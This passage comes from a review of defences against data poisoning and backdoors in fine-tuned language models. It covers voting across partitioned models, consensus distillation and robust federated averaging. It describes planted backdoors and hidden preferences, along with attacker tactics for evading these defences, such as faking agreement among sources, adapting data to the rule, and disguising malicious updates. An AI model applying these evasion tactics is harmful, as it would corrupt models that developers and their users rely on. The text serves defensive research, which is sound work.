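Researchers have rarely tested these methods on fine-tuned language models, and no test seems to have used data from real, independent suppliers. The most direct test of partition and voting is by Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. Two good answers can use different words, so their models vote on one token at a time. Each model reads the same question and partial answer and proposes the next token, and the winning token is added to the answer.

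They distinguish guaranteeing that an attacker can't change the answer at all from guaranteeing that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful answer, which is usually easier. In the phone company's vote of 14 to 7, an attacker must change four models' votes to change the winner, but eight to make a third answer win if no model had voted for it, assuming ties don't go to the attacker.

In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained a small model, with about 1 billion parameters, to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 groups of 100, fine-tuned a copy of the model on each group, and had the copies vote on which tool to use. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to change the chosen tool. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original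 model. The comparison doesn't include a single model fine-tuned on all the examples, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by splitting the data.

Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made the system almost six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

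The guarantees were much weaker for open-ended conversation. Ghitu and Wicker divided a preference dataset into 20 groups and trained three kinds of model with 1 to 4 billion parameters. With one poisoned example and ordinary voting, they could guarantee that about the first six tokens of an answer would stay the same. With nine, they could guarantee less than one token on average. Guarantees against a particular unsafe answer covered 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned example and 8 or 9 with nine examples.

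Voting did better against an actual attack than the guarantees suggest. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to promote targets such as Tesla and Starbucks, the attack success rate was as high as 48.9% for a single model. For a vote among 20 models, the rate never exceeded 5.7% and was lower than the single model's in every test. However, Ghitu and Wicker list backdoors with triggers as an open problem. Their guarantees are also based on the number of poisoned examples rather than suppliers, so in the tool experiment a supplier with 500 well-placed examples, 1% of the data, could have poisoned every group.

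### Keeping only what the sources agree on

Voting requires the developer to run every model for every answer. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, avoid this by using the separate models only to write new training data. They fine-tune one model on each source, have these models jointly write new answers to all the questions, and then train a fresh model on those answers. The developer runs only this last model, which was not trained on any supplier's original answers.

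The models write each answer one token at a time, and the developer can combine their predictions in different ways. Suppose Michael asks the phone company a question. The German backdoor is in contractor A's examples but not contractor B's, and the original model would rarely start an answer in German.

| First word | Original model | Model A | Model B | Average | Minimum rule | Base-relative rule |
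|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1% | 90% | 1% | 45.5% | 9% | 1% |
| English | 99% | 10% | 99% | 54.5% | 91% | 99% |

Averaging keeps about half of the backdoor. The minimum rule takes the lower of the two probabilities for each word and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The base-relative rule changes the original model's probability only if every source moved it in the same direction. It then applies the smallest of those changes. Only contractor A's examples made German more likely, so the rule ignores that change.

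Narang and colleagues first taught two models to end every answer with a joke, which represented the useful skill, and to begin it with a label that was different for each model. A new model trained on answers from the minimum rule ended 94.1% of its answers with a joke and never used either label. They then replaced the labels with a hidden liking for pandas or eagles, passed on through lists of numbers. With the base-relative rule, the new model included the joke in 86.2% of answers and showed only 0.55 percentage points of extra preference for the two animals. Pooling the data or averaging the models' parameters also kept the jokes but left more of the unwanted behaviour.

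A more practical test combined a useful task, recognising what a user wants, with harmful medical advice. Up to three of the four models had learned to give the bad advice. After training on the answers the models agreed on, the new model recognised requests correctly about 87% of the time, as the separate models did, and gave bad medical advice in 2.5% to 5% of its answers. The method could resist a corrupt majority because all four models had to agree, so one clean source could block a change.

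Requiring all sources to agree also lets a single source block something useful. When the researchers removed the jokes from one of four sources, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 answers, while a rule requiring only three of the four sources to agree produced 104. But in the medical test, the same three-source rule let through bad advice in 1%, 16% and 45% of answers with one, two and three bad sources, respectively. The developer therefore has to guess how many sources might share a fault. A malicious supplier might also exploit the minimum rule by leaving out whatever it wants to stop the model from learning.

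Differences in wording cause a similar problem. When one source introduced its jokes with "Joke" and the other with "Humor", the minimum rule kept only 5 of 128. A version that treated similar phrases as agreement kept 111. Data from real suppliers differs in many more ways than one label, and Narang and colleagues leave those differences for future work.

These results are promising, but they come from controlled tests in which the researchers made the sources themselves. In the medical test, the four models came from only two datasets, one with bad advice and one without, and models trained on the same data differed only in their random starting conditions. None of the planted behaviours depended on a trigger. Narang and colleagues warn that an attacker who poses as several sources can create false agreement, and that nobody has tested the method against suppliers who know the rule and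 adapt their data to it. They also say their experiments don't establish that independently collected datasets differ in the way the method needs.

### Robust averaging in federated training

In federated training, the central server normally averages the participants' changes to the model. Suppose five participants propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0 to one parameter. The average is 1.16, almost entirely because of the last participant. The median is 0.2, and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, is 0.23. Another method, Krum, selects the participant whose whole set of changes is closest to those of its neighbours.

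Konstantinov and colleagues report that earlier work on robust averaging reached a bound of 1/√(km) + α/√m + 1/m, nearly the same as their own bound for comparing datasets, again with fewer than half of the participants corrupt. The earlier proofs assume conditions, such as a smooth or convex measure of error, that large neural networks generally don't satisfy.

Robust averaging seems to reduce ordinary performance very little, if at all. *ProtegoFed* (2026) compares several defences for federated instruction tuning under four backdoor attacks. On one set of factual questions, accuracy was between 41.6% and 46.4% with no defence, and between 44.1% and 46.7% with Krum, the median or the trimmed mean. These figures don't measure attack success, so they are not evidence that the methods protect against backdoors.

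*ProtegoFed* is designed for poison scattered among the participants' data, which is the hardest case for any method that relies on an honest majority. If most participants have unknowingly copied examples from the same poisoned public dataset, the median change will contain the backdoor too. Attackers can also make their changes look normal enough to get past a server that rejects only unusual ones. *Federated Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an attack in which the attacker chooses a trigger so that learning the backdoor changes the model in nearly the same direction as learning the proper task.
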